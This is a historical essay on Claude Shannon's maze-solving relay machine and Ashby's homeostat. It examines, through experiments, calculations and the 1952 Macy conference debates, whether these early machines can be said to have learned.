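Psychologists were having a similar argument about rats. In 1948 Edward Tolman proposed that "something like a field map of the environment" forms in a rat's brain, which he called a cognitive map. His rats had learned a maze before they were given any reward for running it. His opponents treated learning as the strengthening of connections between stimuli and responses. Tolman compared their picture of the nervous system to a telephone switchboard, and thought the brain was more like a map control room.

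Shannon built his machine from telephone relays, and it worked much as Tolman's opponents thought a rat did. Arriving in a square was the stimulus, and the stored direction determined the response. The circuit did not combine the 25 directions into a map of the maze.

Tolman also distinguished narrow maps from broad ones. A strip map connects the animal's position to the goal by a single path. A comprehensive map covers the surrounding area, so the animal can still choose a sensible route if it starts somewhere else or somebody blocks the usual path. To find out which kind rats had, Tolman and his colleagues Benbow Ritchie and Donald Kalish trained rats to run across a circular table and along an indirect path to food. After twelve trials over four nights, they blocked the path and added a fan of new ones. The rats ran a few inches along most of these and then chose one. The most popular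 path led to a point about four inches in front of where the food had been.

The experiment is weaker evidence for a comprehensive map than its fame suggests, because a lamp shone along the last stretch to the food during training and the rats may have steered by the light. *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps*, a Korean review of studies that used this maze, points out that textbooks seldom mention the follow-up research. It cites one researcher who argued in 1996 that the concept of a cognitive map was no longer useful, and another who argued that year for dropping the assumption that mammals form such maps.

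The machine's memory was broader than a strip map, because the arrows worked from every square the finger had visited, but much narrower than a comprehensive map. An experiment by Kenneth Spence and Ronald Lippitt at the University of Iowa, which Tolman considered probably the best of its kind, shows the difference. They let rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty run a Y-shaped maze with food at the end of the left arm and water at the end of the right. After seven days they made some rats hungry and the others thirsty. On the first trial the hungry rats went left more often than right, and the thirsty ones did the reverse. The rats had stored the way to both places and could use whichever one they needed, while Shannon's machine would have had only one arrow at the fork.

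### Switching off and starting again

The simplest way to make the machine forget was to switch it off. The relays needed current to stay closed, so they opened when the power went off, and the machine lost the route. When Shannon mentioned this at the meeting, Savage asked whether the relays were then in a neutral position. Shannon replied that the position was only nominal and had no meaning.

Each square's two relays have four combinations, and all four stand for directions, so none is left to mark a square as unvisited. After a power cut, every square holds the same direction, north in the examples here. The circuit treats that direction as it would if the finger had gone that way.

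The other kind of forgetting happened while the machine was running, when the move counter returned it to the exploration strategy after a failed run. The switch did not erase the arrows, which stayed in the relays until the finger left each square again, but the machine now used them differently. Teuber asked whether it had to relearn the whole maze or could still use part of what it had learned. Shannon said it could not use any of the old information and, after a comment from Savage, added that the information was doing harm.

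The search rules explain how correct information can hinder the machine. The finger tries the remembered direction first under the goal strategy but last under the exploration strategy, even when that direction is still correct.

The six-square maze shows how much this can lengthen a search. With the goal in square 5 and every arrow at north, the finger starts in square 4 and reaches the goal in three moves. The arrows then hold a perfect solution, with square 2 pointing south to the goal. If the finger goes back to square 4 and the machine switches to exploration with those arrows kept, the finger turns away from south in square 2 and makes the same 11-move detour as in the comparison with depth-first search, so the machine would have done better with its memory erased and every arrow back at north.

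*Electrical Engineering* gives a more favourable account of the mouse version. According to the article, after a change to the maze the mouse had to explore the new paths but readily remembered the unchanged parts of the old path. Shannon's answer to Teuber doesn't necessarily contradict this. Under the goal strategy, when a new partition blocks an arrow, the finger tries the other sides in turn. If the detour brings it to a square from which the old arrows still lead to the goal, it follows them without starting again. The old arrows are no longer useful when the detour leads into a loop and the counter runs out, as happened in Shannon's demonstration.

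### Bigelow's proposal

Bigelow suggested that the machine revise one stored choice at a time instead of giving up the whole solution. Shannon replied that this would be slow.

A new partition might make a single arrow useless and leave the rest of the route sound, so erasing only that arrow would preserve the good directions. But the machine has no way to identify the bad one. A finger going round in a loop may be following old arrows that never touch a wall, and the counter registers only that the run has gone on too long.

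A rough calculation supports Shannon. Suppose the stored route passes through ten squares and one arrow needs changing. Each arrow has three alternatives, so there are 30 possible corrections. If the machine needs 24 moves to find out that a correction has failed, trying them all takes up to 720 moves. A fresh exploration typically took between 100 and 200. A detour often runs through several squares whose arrows point the wrong way, and then changing one arrow would not be enough. If two arrows have to change together, there are 405 combinations, and the limit rises to 9,720 moves. These figures are upper limits, because many bad corrections would show up sooner, when the finger hit a wall.

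Part of the difficulty was the kind of memory Shannon had chosen. His two relays could store a direction but not a degree of confidence in it, so every correction erased the previous direction. In the summer of 1951, the mathematician Marvin Minsky and the physicist Dean Edmonds began building another maze-solving machine, SNARC, at Harvard. According to MIT Technology Review, SNARC made a choice more probable each time that choice turned out to be correct. A machine that stores probabilities can make a choice less likely after a failure without discarding it.

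## Whether the machine learned

Psychologists and engineers in the United States had been building machines meant to learn since the late 1920s, before SNARC, and some of these machines ran mazes. The builders readily said that their machines learned. They were arguing against psychologists such as William McDougall, who held that no machine could change its behaviour on the basis of memory, and a machine that did better on its second try was enough to refute him. That improvement is not enough for people who expect a learner to shorten its route, or to get better at solving mazes it has never seen.

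### Learning machines of the 1930s

Much of this work followed Clark Hull, a psychologist who explained learning by conditioned reflexes. In Ivan Pavlov's experiments, a dog that repeatedly heard a bell before it was fed began to salivate at the bell alone. In 1929 Hull and the chemist H. D. Baernstein announced an electrical circuit that imitated this, which Cordeschi (1991) describes in *The Discovery of the Artificial*. It had one push button that stood for the food and lit a lamp, and another that stood for the bell and at first did not light it. If the experimenter held down the bell button for a couple of seconds and then pressed the food button, a current warmed a tube of liquid until a column of mercury rose and closed a contact. For some time afterwards, the bell button alone lit the lamp.

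Hull expected that engineers could combine such units into machines that learned by trial and error. In 1935 the psychologist Douglas Ellson built a simple one. An iron pendulum hung among three electromagnets and swung to whichever pulled hardest. The weakest magnet stood for the goal. An automatic device strengthened this magnet when the pendulum reached it, and weakened each of the others when the pendulum went to it. The pendulum took six trials to reach the goal magnet in the first round, and four, two and one in later rounds. Hull had worked out the same series on paper in 1930 for an imaginary animal.

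Thomas Ross's 1933 maze machine, pictured on the Cyberneticzoo page *1933*, had a feeler that followed the slots of a comb-shaped maze, a predecessor of the finger on Shannon's machine. Two years later Ross and Stevenson Smith, a psychologist at the University of Washington, finished a "mechanical rat", a motor-driven, three-wheeled device that ran along a 40-foot wooden track with twelve forks. At each fork it first turned right. When it hit the end of a blind alley, it backed up past the fork and took the left branch. A disk inside it carried twelve tabs, one for each fork, and the position of each tab recorded which way to turn. By the end of the track the disk had made one full turn and was ready to steer the next run, which the rat completed without an error.

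The press reports collected in *Mechanical Rat Finds Way in Maze* quote Smith as saying that the machine "remembers what it has learned far better than any man or animal", since no living creature could be relied on to make no mistakes after one practice run. He meant this as praise, but it also shows how little the machine resembled a rat. Cordeschi remarks that such perfection, unlike any animal's, could have given critics a new argument.

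Ross made a narrower claim. In 1938 he mocked the people who had said "That is intelligent behavior - a machine could never do that", since his machine now did it. He also warned against taking the machine for a copy of the brain. He wrote that it showed that some machine could produce this kind of behaviour, and that several quite different mechanisms might produce it equally well. Newspapers were less careful. A 1934 article in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive, said that the machines of Hull's circle could be "taught" and had a learning curve much like a human being's. This was accurate for a device such as Ellson's, but Ross and Smith's rat made one bad run and then good ones, with no gradual improvement.

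### A better second run

Shannon's machine improved just as abruptly, from a first run full of collisions to a second run with none. By the measure psychologists had used on rats since 1900, both the finger machine and the mouse version learned.

The cause of the improvement also supports calling it learning. Shannon's machine did better because its relays now held directions that depended on where the partitions stood. A different maze would have left different directions, which would have been useless in the first one. Nobody says that equipment has learned when it works better after a few minutes because it has warmed up.

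A recording could also pass this test. If somebody had steered the finger to the goal by hand while a tape stored the sequence of moves, playing back the tape would have produced a faultless second run. The disk in Ross and Smith's rat was much like such a tape, because it stored choices in the order the rat met the forks. Cordeschi describes a maze in which every right turn was a blind alley, so the order made no difference. In a maze with some blind alleys on the left, a rat that started at the fifth fork with its disk in the starting position would have used the setting for the first fork.

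Shannon's machine stored a direction for each place instead, so it could start from any square that the finger had visited. It could also add to its stored directions over several runs. In his 1953 survey, Shannon wrote that the operator could start the mouse in one unexplored part after another until it had built up a complete pattern, after which it would go straight to the goal from anywhere. This ability, which the mechanical rat lacked, is the best reason to treat Shannon's machine as more than a recorder.

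### Changing the maze

A person who knows a building still knows the rest of it when one corridor is closed for repairs. After a similar change to the maze, Shannon's machine could use its old directions only if a detour happened to lead back to them, and once the move counter had run out, those directions hindered it.

A simpler change would have defeated Shannon's machine entirely. Suppose the maze fills a three-by-three block in one corner of the grid, and the operator rebuilds the same maze, with the same goal, one square further east. A rat, or a child with a pencil, might well recognise it. The machine stored its directions by square, so nearly all of them would now belong to the wrong part of the maze.

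In the 1950s J. A. Deutsch, a young psychologist at Oxford, built a machine that could cope with such changes, and he described it in "A Machine with Insight". It was a trolley with a headlamp that triggered photoelectric cells at important points in the maze. According to the science writer Martin Gardner, quoted on the Cyberneticzoo page *1954*, the machine could apply its training in one maze to another with different lengths and shapes, as long as the passages connected in the same way, and it could use short cuts added to the maze. Deutsch also built it to combine routes it had learned separately, which Shannon's machine could not do because it stored only one direction for each square.

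Deutsch's machine was not much bigger than Shannon's. It used 23 relays and only three positions on each of six uniselectors, which are rotary switches from telephone exchanges. It did better because it stored how the parts of the maze were connected. The comparison suggests that Shannon's machine failed this test because of its design, not because it was built from relays.

### Shorter routes and potatoes

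At the Macy meeting, Pitts asked whether the machine's strategy was fixed or random. It was fixed, so once the machine had found the goal, it followed the same directions on every run and could never discover a better route.

The remembered route can be much longer than necessary, even in a five-by-five grid with no partitions. Suppose the finger starts in the south-west corner, the goal is the next square to the north, and every remembered direction is set to north. Under the exploration strategy, the finger turns counterclockwise from north, finds the outer wall to the west and south, and leaves to the east. It goes along the whole bottom row, up one square, and back along the row above, reaching the goal on its ninth move. It repeats this nine-move route on every later run, although the goal is only one move from the start.

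Bigelow raised this weakness when he asked about learning the shortest path. To compare routes, a machine needs some record of their lengths. Each square's distance to the goal could be up to 24 moves, so storing it would take five relays a square. That comes to 125 relays for the whole grid, compared with about 75 in the entire finger machine.

Savage gave the example of peeling potatoes. Someone who already knows one way to peel them may or may not benefit from looking for a better one. The search takes time and may turn up nothing, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how many potatoes are left. Savage specialized in decisions under uncertainty, where this is a real problem that researchers now call the trade-off between exploration and exploitation.

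Two small mazes show why no simple rule settles when to make the machine explore again. In the empty grid, renewed exploration would have shortened the route immediately. The corner square now holds "east", so the machine would first try north, a quarter turn counterclockwise, and the finger would touch the goal on that move. Every later run would take one move instead of nine. In the six-square maze with the goal in square 5, the machine already has the best route, which takes three moves. A new search there takes eleven moves and ends with the same route.

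Shannon's machine went back to searching only after 24 moves without success, so it responded to failure but could not weigh whether a better method was worth looking for. People give up methods that fail, but they also replace methods that work with better ones.

With a random element, the machine might have found short cuts, but it would also have wasted some moves. Building chance into a learning machine was contentious at the time, according to the Cyberneticzoo page *1962*. R. J. Lee had designed an artificial neuron that used electrical noise to switch between several ways of responding, and spent more time in those that gave good results. The idea first appeared in print in July 1953, in a letter to the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction*. Shannon had recommended the letter for publication, so his own choice of a fixed strategy evidently did not come from an objection in principle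 to using chance.

### Learning how to learn

In 1942 Gregory Bateson distinguished two kinds of improvement in learning. He used "proto-learning" for the improvement of someone who practises one list of nonsense syllables and makes fewer mistakes each time. After learning many such lists, the person also needs less practice to learn a new one, and Bateson called this deutero-learning, or learning to learn. He had put the distinction to the Macy group at its first meeting.

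In 1949 the psychologist Harry Harlow published an experiment in which he showed monkeys two different objects with food hidden under one of them, let them choose several times, and then started again with a new pair. A monkey could only guess on its first choice, but after that it could always find the food by staying with the object if there was food under it and switching if there was not. In the early problems the monkeys' second choices were not much better than chance. After about 300 problems their second choices were right well over nine times in ten, even though the objects were new to them, because they had learned how this sort of problem works.

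Shannon's machine would have shown no such improvement. There is no reason to expect that it needed fewer steps in its hundredth maze than in its first. Directions left over from the previous maze might shorten or lengthen a search, but the circuit stored nothing about mazes in general. If the operator had put the goal in the north-east corner every day for a month, the finger would still have started each search by turning counterclockwise.

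Shannon once made the machine much better at searching by having the finger skip the side it had come in by. The machine's own experience had no part in this improvement.

### How Shannon graded it

Two years after the meeting, Shannon offered a rough definition of learning in "Computers and Automata", though he said the word was as hard to define to everyone's satisfaction as "thinking" or "consciousness". By his definition, an organism or machine is learning to adapt to a class of environments if its success in them tends to improve over time. This is relative to a measure of success that can be applied over short periods. His example was a chess machine that wins more often as it gets older, where the environments are its opponents.

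Under this definition, whether a machine learns depends on the chosen environments and measure of success. Shannon's maze-solver learns if the environment is one maze and success means reaching the goal quickly. If the environments are all the mazes an operator might build, each presented once, its success does not improve, so it is not learning. Shannon also thought that learning was a matter of degree and counted for more when a machine could adapt to a broader and more complex class of environments.

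Shannon put the maze-solver under the heading "Learning Machines", but he made only modest claims for it. It was one of several attempts at simple learning machines, and it showed "at a very primitive level" the abilities to solve problems by trial and error, repeat the solutions without the errors, add new information to a partial solution, and forget a solution that no longer applied. He did not list the ability to improve a solution or to get better at finding solutions. The mouse, in his words, "blunders about" until it finds the food box.

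The same paper ranks game-playing machines by sophistication. The simplest look up each move in a "dictionary" that lists the right reply to every position. Next are machines that calculate a perfect move from a formula, which works for games such as Nim, followed by machines that apply general principles that are usually right. The most sophisticated start with the rules and improve through experience. Many people had built machines of the first two kinds, and a few had built machines of the third. Shannon wrote that learning game-players were like the weather in Mark Twain's remark, in that everybody talked about them but nobody did anything about them.

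In this ranking, a machine could be skilled without learning. Shannon and his colleague E. F. Moore had built a machine for the board game Hex that won about seventy per cent of its games against people when it moved first, and often surprised its designers with odd moves that turned out to be sound. It played by a general principle and learned nothing. The maze-solver was far less impressive, but it changed with experience.

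The maze-solver combines the two ends of Shannon's scale. Once it has solved a maze, its 25 stored directions are a dictionary, with one entry for each square. The machine, not a designer, filled in these entries by trial and error, which is the first on Shannon's list of ways a game-player might learn. It used none of the other methods he suggested, which were imitating a stronger opponent, taking approval or correction from a teacher, and analysing its own mistakes to find general principles.

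### Machines changed by reward

SNARC learned from its operator's approval, as Marvin Minsky explained in a recorded interview for Web of Stories. The machine had 40 artificial neurons and was about the size of a grand piano. Each neuron had a knob, like a volume control, that set the probability that a signal would get through. If a signal did get through, a capacitor held a charge for a few seconds, recording that the neuron had just fired. When the machine did something the operator liked, the operator pressed a button. A motor then pulled a chain connected to all 40 knobs, but it turned only the knobs of neurons that had fired recently, and it turned the most recent ones furthest. Those neurons became more likely to pass a signal next time.

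Minsky and Dean Edmonds connected their machine's neurons at random and gave it a copy of Shannon's maze. It learned slowly, couldn't learn some things at all, and was much worse at the task than Shannon's machine. Soon after the first experiments, Minsky concluded that the theory behind their machine wasn't good enough.

Ten years later the British researcher Donald Michie made a learning machine without any electricity. He used about 300 matchboxes, one for each position the machine might face in noughts and crosses, and filled them with coloured beads that stood for the possible moves. To make a move, he took a bead at random from the box for the current position. If the machine won, he returned each bead it had used to its box with three more of the same colour. After a draw he returned each bead with one more, and after a loss he kept the beads out. The box for the opening move started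 with four beads of each of three colours, so each opening had a one in three chance. A win in the first game raised the chance of repeating its opening to seven in 15, or 47 per cent, while a loss lowered it to three in 11, or 27 per cent.

Shannon's machine had nothing that worked like the button or the extra beads. Its relays stored an exit into a dead end the same way they stored an exit towards the goal. Touching the goal strengthened neither, and only stopped the machine from overwriting the stored exits.

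This worked because a maze is reliable. An opening that let the finger through a minute ago will let it through again, so one success is enough evidence. An opponent at noughts and crosses may answer the same move well one day and badly the next. A player that kept only the last move it had tried would depend entirely on its latest game, while the beads combine evidence from many games. Shannon's machine learned faster than SNARC or the matchboxes because its method relied on stronger assumptions about the world, and it would have been useless where those assumptions were false.

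Researchers in reinforcement learning, the field that grew out of such reward-based machines, call a rule that gives an action for every situation a "policy". Shannon's 25 directions are a policy in this sense, with the squares as the situations and the four sides as the actions. But a reinforcement learner usually keeps adjusting its policy to collect more reward, for example by finding a shorter path, while Shannon's machine stopped at the first policy that worked.

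### Mitchell's definition

In *Machine Learning* (1997), the computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave what has become the standard textbook definition of learning. A program learns from experience if its performance at some class of tasks, by some measure, improves with that experience. This is close to Shannon's 1953 definition. The main difference is that Shannon mentioned only the passage of time, not experience, so a machine that improves by warming up might have met his definition but does not meet Mitchell's.

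The answer for Shannon's machine again depends on what one puts into the definition:

| Task | Experience | Measure | Does it improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal from the same start in an unchanged maze | One search | Moves and collisions | Yes, once |
| Reach the goal from any square of an unchanged maze | Searches from several starting squares | Number of squares from which it goes straight to the goal | Yes, until it knows every square |
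| Find a short route in an unchanged maze | Repeated successful runs | Moves per run | No |
| Find the goal in a new maze | Searches in earlier mazes | Moves per search | No |

Shannon's machine therefore learned by the modern definition, but the task was small. The definition is also easy to meet. Mitchell himself pointed out that it covers a database that answers more questions correctly after users enter new records. The maze-solver has a slightly stronger claim to learning, because it collected its own information by moving through the maze and hitting walls.

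### What Shannon had already solved

The strongest reason to deny that the machine learned is that Shannon had done the difficult part. He chose a search rule certain to reach the goal, a memory with room for exactly the information it needed, and a signal to start again when the old solution failed. The machine only had to follow his instructions and record a direction for each of the maze's 25 squares.

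Maurice Wilkes, who had built one of the first working computers at Cambridge, argued in the article printed immediately before Shannon's survey that the programmer of a learning program was still programming the machine's actions, only "at one remove". His example was a program that printed figures and became more likely to print a figure whenever the operator approved of it. It appeared to acquire a conditioned reflex, but no operator could have taught it to print different figures after alternate stimuli, because its programmer had not thought of that. Wilkes had said something similar in The Spectator (1951), where he described how machines could modify their own programmes "in ways laid down by the programmer". He wanted a generalized learning program that could be taught things its author had never considered, and he thought this would need entirely new ideas.

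Mendon-Plasek finds in *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning* that researchers working on pattern recognition in the early 1950s often justified machine learning by its capacity for "originality". Shannon's machine failed that standard, because anyone who knew the partitions and the state of the relays could predict its every move. Minsky's 1961 survey of artificial intelligence divided the field into search, pattern recognition, learning, planning and induction. The clever part of Shannon's machine, its exploration rule, belongs under search rather than learning.

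But Wilkes's argument proves less than it seems to, because Shannon had solved the problem of how to search any maze on the grid, not the particular maze that an operator set up. The operator could choose from about a trillion arrangements of partitions after the machine was finished, and its relays then stored a route that nobody had put there. Alan Turing (1950) addressed the apparent paradox of a machine that follows fixed rules and yet learns. He suggested that the rules that change during learning are lesser ones that hold only for a time. In Shannon's machine, "turn counterclockwise from the remembered direction" never changes, while "leave this square to the east" lasts only until the finger next leaves that square by another side.

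If a machine didn't count as learning because its method of learning was built in, rats wouldn't count either. A rat is born with a nervous system that can form memories, yet people still say that the rat, rather than evolution, learned the way to the food.

A better objection is that the method was narrow. Rats learn mazes with the same brain that learns which foods made them ill and which sounds mean danger. Shannon's machine learned routes well, but only to a single goal on a single grid. It would have needed rewiring to visit two goals in turn.

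## The 1952 dispute over whether Ashby's homeostat learned

On 20 March 1952, a year after Shannon showed his finger machine, the Macy group argued about whether the homeostat had learned. The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby had brought the machine from England to the group's ninth conference. The machine's name comes from homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps its temperature and other vital quantities roughly constant.

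The homeostat had four needles that normally rested near the middle of their range. When somebody changed the wiring and the needles swung away, the machine switched from one electrical setting to another until they settled again. Ashby thought that animals learn to cope with their surroundings in much the same way. Asaro explains in *An historical essay on cybernetics* that Ashby's theory accounted for both learning and biological adaptation by a single kind of physical mechanism.

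### How the homeostat worked

Ashby built the homeostat in his spare time from war-surplus parts, including switch gear from Royal Air Force bomb controls. The University of Illinois Archives date its successful testing to March 1948. *Merging the Natural with the Artificial* (Malapi-Nelson, 2015) describes how the parts fitted together.

Each of the four units has a magnet on a pivot, with a wire attached that dips into a trough of water. Electrodes at the two ends of the trough make the voltage vary along its length, so the voltage the wire picks up depends on which way the magnet points. That voltage controls the current the unit sends to the other three. The currents it receives from them pass through coils that turn its magnet, so each magnet's position affects the other three.

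Each current passed through one control that set its direction and another that set how much of it reached the coil. A uniselector, the rotary telephone switch that Deutsch also used, could change these settings automatically. It had 25 positions, which Ashby wired with values from a printed table of random numbers. Four uniselectors gave 25<sup>4</sup>, or 390,625, combinations.

Ashby used the term "essential variable" for anything an organism must keep within limits to stay alive, such as its body temperature. The needles represented these variables, with the centre as the ideal position and 45 degrees to either side counted as lethal. A needle's uniselector moved only when the needle reached 45 degrees. A relay then closed and moved the uniselector to another position, which changed how the other units pushed the magnet. If the new setting also failed, the relay closed again. The switching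 stopped once the needles came to rest at the centre, and from then on they returned there after a small push.

A simplified version with two units shows why some settings work and others don't. Let *x* and *y* be the distances of the two needles from the centre, and suppose that each needle would drift back if left alone. The second pushes the first with strength *a*, and the first pushes the second with strength *b*:

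```
dx/dt = -x + ay
dy/dt = -y + bx
```

The needles settle if the product *ab* is less than 1 and move away from the centre if it is greater than 1. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, the product is 2, so each needle pushes the other outward until one reaches its limit. If the uniselector then changes *b* to −1, the product is −2 and the needles swing back to the centre.

Hayles (1994) explains in *Boundary Disputes* that the operator could treat some units as an organism and the others as its environment. In the two-unit version, *a* can stand for an environment that the experimenter controls and *b* for the organism's setting.

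### What the members said

Ashby began by comparing living things to an engineer at a ship's control panel who has to keep a row of needles within their proper limits. He wrote the environment as an operator *E* and the organism's task as finding the inverse of *E*, a response that cancels the environment's effect. He then asked whether *E* could be rigorously defined in complicated cases, and Bigelow answered "In general, no". Hayles takes this to mean that the organism cannot always find an inverse, but in the wording Malapi-Nelson quotes, Ashby was asking only about the definition.

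The zoologist Evelyn Hutchinson doubted that the homeostat's switching resembled the way simple animals search. He said that an ant looking for sugar on a table did not show the same fluttering oscillation. Ashby replied that observers had repeatedly described random trying in organisms from single-celled *Paramecium* upwards. When the physician Henry Quastler suggested that Ashby would surely allow other ways for an organism to find a favourable condition, Ashby said he knew of none.

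Bigelow then asked how the "random discovery of an equilibrium" was comparable to learning. Ashby first told him that it didn't matter, and said, "Your opinion is as good as mine." Bigelow persisted, saying that an animal in a maze does something people call learning and asking what the homeostat did that was like it. The engineer Jerome Wiesner remarked that Shannon's mouse came close to being a learning machine. Bigelow agreed that this was the point. He granted that the homeostat found a solution, but added, "I merely wonder why finding a solution necessarily implies that it learns anything". Ashby answered that the word "learning", when used objectively and without considering introspection, is based on observations of this sort.

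J. Z. Young, a British zoologist who spoke about learning in octopuses at the same conference, said the homeostat "doesn't show change of state". He considered the essence of learning to be that a system has different properties after going through a procedure. Ashby asked whether an animal behaves differently after it has learned something. Bigelow said yes, and Ashby replied, "Well, the homeostat behaves differently."

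This did not satisfy Bigelow. He described a box with a ball bearing inside and a hole in the bottom. If somebody keeps banging the box, the ball eventually falls through, and Bigelow said that would be learning by Ashby's standard. Pitts thought the homeostat was "a bit better than that". When Bigelow asked whether he considered it a learning device as it stood, Pitts said, "Yes, I should say so." McCulloch asked Bigelow whether Shannon's mouse was a learning device, and Bigelow said, "Surely." McCulloch concluded that the homeostat learned "in just that sense Shannon's mouse learns how to run one maze".

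These last remarks show that Pitts and McCulloch thought the homeostat learned. Malapi-Nelson reads them as general agreement, but Bigelow's "Surely" was about Shannon's machine, and he does not accept McCulloch's conclusion anywhere later in Malapi-Nelson's extracts.

### The objection

Nobody at the meeting set out the case against the homeostat as a formal argument, but Bigelow's and Young's remarks suggest one:

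1. A system learns only if it keeps some gain from its experience.
2. The homeostat finds a stable setting at random and loses it at the next change, so it keeps no gain.
3. Therefore the homeostat does not learn.

Most people at the time would have accepted the first premise. R. Thomson and W. Sluckin, in a 1953 article quoted on the Cyberneticzoo page *1950-1*, wrote that solving a problem makes later success in similar situations easier and quicker. The premise also explains why the ball bearing has not learned, since it has changed without becoming better at anything.

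The second premise is false if taken literally. The uniselectors stay in their new positions, and the needles now settle after a push that would have sent them to their limits under the old setting. This improvement lasts as long as the environment stays the same. Young was wrong to say that the machine showed no change of state, unless by "state" he meant something narrower than the positions of its uniselectors.

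The premise is stronger if the gain has to persist after a change. Suppose the uniselector in the two-unit version can set *b* to any of five values, and the experimenter can reverse a wire to change *a* from 2 to −2. The table gives the product *ab* in each case.

| Organism's setting *b* | Environment *a* = 2 | Environment *a* = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −4, stable | 4, unstable |
| −1 | −2, stable | 2, unstable |
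| ¼ | ½, stable | −½, stable |
| 1 | 2, unstable | −2, stable |
| 2 | 4, unstable | −4, stable |

If the homeostat settles on −1 and the experimenter reverses the wire, the needles run away and the machine starts a new search, which may end at 1. When the experimenter restores the original wiring, the machine has to search a third time, even though −1 worked with that wiring before, because it stores only its present setting.

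The exception is ¼, which is stable in both environments. Once the machine lands on it, reversing the wire no longer sets off a search. If every draw is equally likely to give any of the five values, each search has a one in three chance of ending there, and the machine has about an 87 per cent chance of having found it after five searches. Ashby had seen this possibility in July 1942, when he wrote that if two environments keep occurring, a system will go on changing until it finds an organisation stable in both, according to the summaries of his journal on ashby.info, a website that publishes his notebooks.

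So the homeostat can keep a gain after its environment changes only if one setting suits both environments. Without the ¼, it would search again after every reversal, no matter how many times it had already been exposed to both.

### Adaptation as a property of the whole

Ashby's answer to Young, that the homeostat behaves differently, was weaker than the account of learning he published the same year. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) wrote that learning usually changes behaviour for the better. A burned child keeps away from the fire, and a child who used the experience to reach the flames faster would seem abnormal to everyone. This requirement excludes Bigelow's ball bearing, but the homeostat meets it because its new setting keeps the needles within limits.

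The book also contains a better reply to the demand for a stored answer. Ashby argued that no part of a nervous system is correct or incorrect by itself. A movement of the tongue is wrong when the teeth are closing and right when they are parting, so correctness depends on how the two movements combine. In his other example, an engine driver pulls a throttle at one signal and pushes it at another. If he crosses to the other side of the cab, the same bend of the elbow has the opposite effect, so responding to the signals with the same movements becomes dangerous.

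On this view, adaptation means that the whole system, organism and environment together, stays within its limits, so it is a mistake to look for learning in a single switch. Whether the setting *b* = −1 is a good one depends on the environment, and it becomes a bad one when the wire is reversed. When the homeostat abandons a setting that has stopped working, it is adapting again, and an animal that kept its old habit would be worse off.

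This answers the complaint that the homeostat gives up its solutions, but not the complaint that it can't get them back. An engine driver who returns to his usual side of the cab does not have to rediscover how the throttle works. Another of Ashby's examples raises the same problem. A microscope reverses the image, so a student has to push the slide to the right to bring in an object that appears too far to the right. After a few days this becomes easy, yet the student can still move a cup across a table in the ordinary way. People keep both skills and use whichever the situation needs, while the homeostat would have to replace one with the other.

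By October 1942 Ashby knew that his theory had this consequence. He asked in his journal whether acquiring a new reaction upsets all the older ones, and decided that it seemed to, although the upset might sometimes be "of zero extent".

### Searching in parts

The same weakness made random search impractically slow in a large system. If only one of the homeostat's 390,625 combinations were stable and the machine drew a new position for all four uniselectors every second, it would need 390,625 draws on average, or about four and a half days. If it could instead find the right position for one uniselector and keep it before going on to the next, it would need an average of 25 draws for each, or 100 in total, and would finish in less than two minutes.

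The difference grows quickly with the number of parts. Ashby (1951) noted in *Volume 15 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal*, which runs into 1952, that selection in stages can cut the time from 2<sup>*p*</sup> to *p* for *p* parts. With 20 two-position switches, this cuts about a million trials to 20. With 1,000 switches, trying every combination at one a second would take more than 10<sup>293</sup> years, while setting the switches one by one would take about 17 minutes.

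Ashby had already answered such figures in 1942, when he wrote that a brain with a million neurons can use any arrangement that produces the required equilibrium, so it does not have to find a single right one. If one combination in a hundred is stable, a random search takes about a hundred draws, however many combinations there are. But every additional requirement reduces the proportion that works. If each of 20 requirements rules out half of the remaining combinations, only about one in a million is left. By the time he wrote *Design for a Brain*, Ashby had concluded that the homeostat's principle was inadequate for systems in which everything affects everything else.

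Ashby's remedy was to include variables, which he called part-functions, that stay constant under some conditions and change under others. At the conference he explained that when variables are locked at constant values, they divide a system into smaller, temporarily independent systems. One part can then keep searching without disturbing another that has already settled.

This method requires some way to tell that a part has succeeded before the whole has. Someone opening a combination lock with four dials can set them one at a time if each dial clicks at the right number, but if the lock gives no sign until all four are right, they can't tell which settings to keep. Ashby's point about the tongue and the teeth makes this a serious difficulty, because it implies that the right behaviour for one part often depends on what the others are doing.

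Ashby therefore relied on an environment whose parts are temporarily, but never permanently, separable. Bigelow objected that the real environment is seldom made up of such parts. Neither man settled the matter, which depends on the task. Someone can learn to tie a shoelace without affecting their knowledge of the way home, but steering a bicycle and balancing on it are harder to learn separately.

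Ashby had already begun a larger machine, the Dispersive and Multistable System, or DAMS, to put the idea into practice. Its neon tubes conducted only above a certain voltage, so some parts could stay isolated while others kept changing. According to Malapi-Nelson, Ashby watched it for two years without seeing it organise itself. He had already noted in his 1951 journal that it was too small to show the effect he wanted. In 1952 he wrote, "The multistable system's problem is to get its forgetting right!" DAMS never showed that a machine built on his principles could do this, so the objection about lost solutions still stood.

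### The homeostat and Shannon's machine

McCulloch's comparison with Shannon's mouse was partly fair. Each machine could solve one problem, keep the solution while conditions stayed the same, and search again when it failed. Both solutions also worked in cases other than the one that produced them. The directions stored in Shannon's machine led to the goal from any square the finger had visited, and the homeostat's needles returned to the centre after many different pushes. But the machines differed in how they searched and in what they kept.

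| | Shannon's machine | Homeostat |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Fixed rule for trying the sides of a square | Switches moving through random values |
| What it stores | One direction for each of 25 squares | One position for each of four uniselectors |
| Sign of success | The finger touches the goal | The needles stay within their limits |
| What restarts the search | 24 moves without reaching the goal | A needle reaches its limit |

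Shannon's fixed search and the homeostat's random search differ less than they seem to. When Wiesner called the homeostat "randomly operated", Ashby objected that its behaviour depended in a definite way on whether the essential variables were inside their limits. The randomness came from a table of random numbers and was fixed in the wiring. But Shannon chose a rule certain to work in any solvable maze, while the homeostat's values were unrelated to the problem it faced. If one setting in ten is stable and every draw is independent, 20 draws will all fail about one time in eight, and the next draw is no more likely to succeed than the first.

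Shannon's machine also built up its solution square by square. A maze is the kind of environment Ashby needed, because the openings in one corner do not change when the finger moves in another. In the homeostat, all four units acted on one another continuously, so a new setting in one could push the other units' needles off center, and the homeostat had nowhere to store a partial solution.

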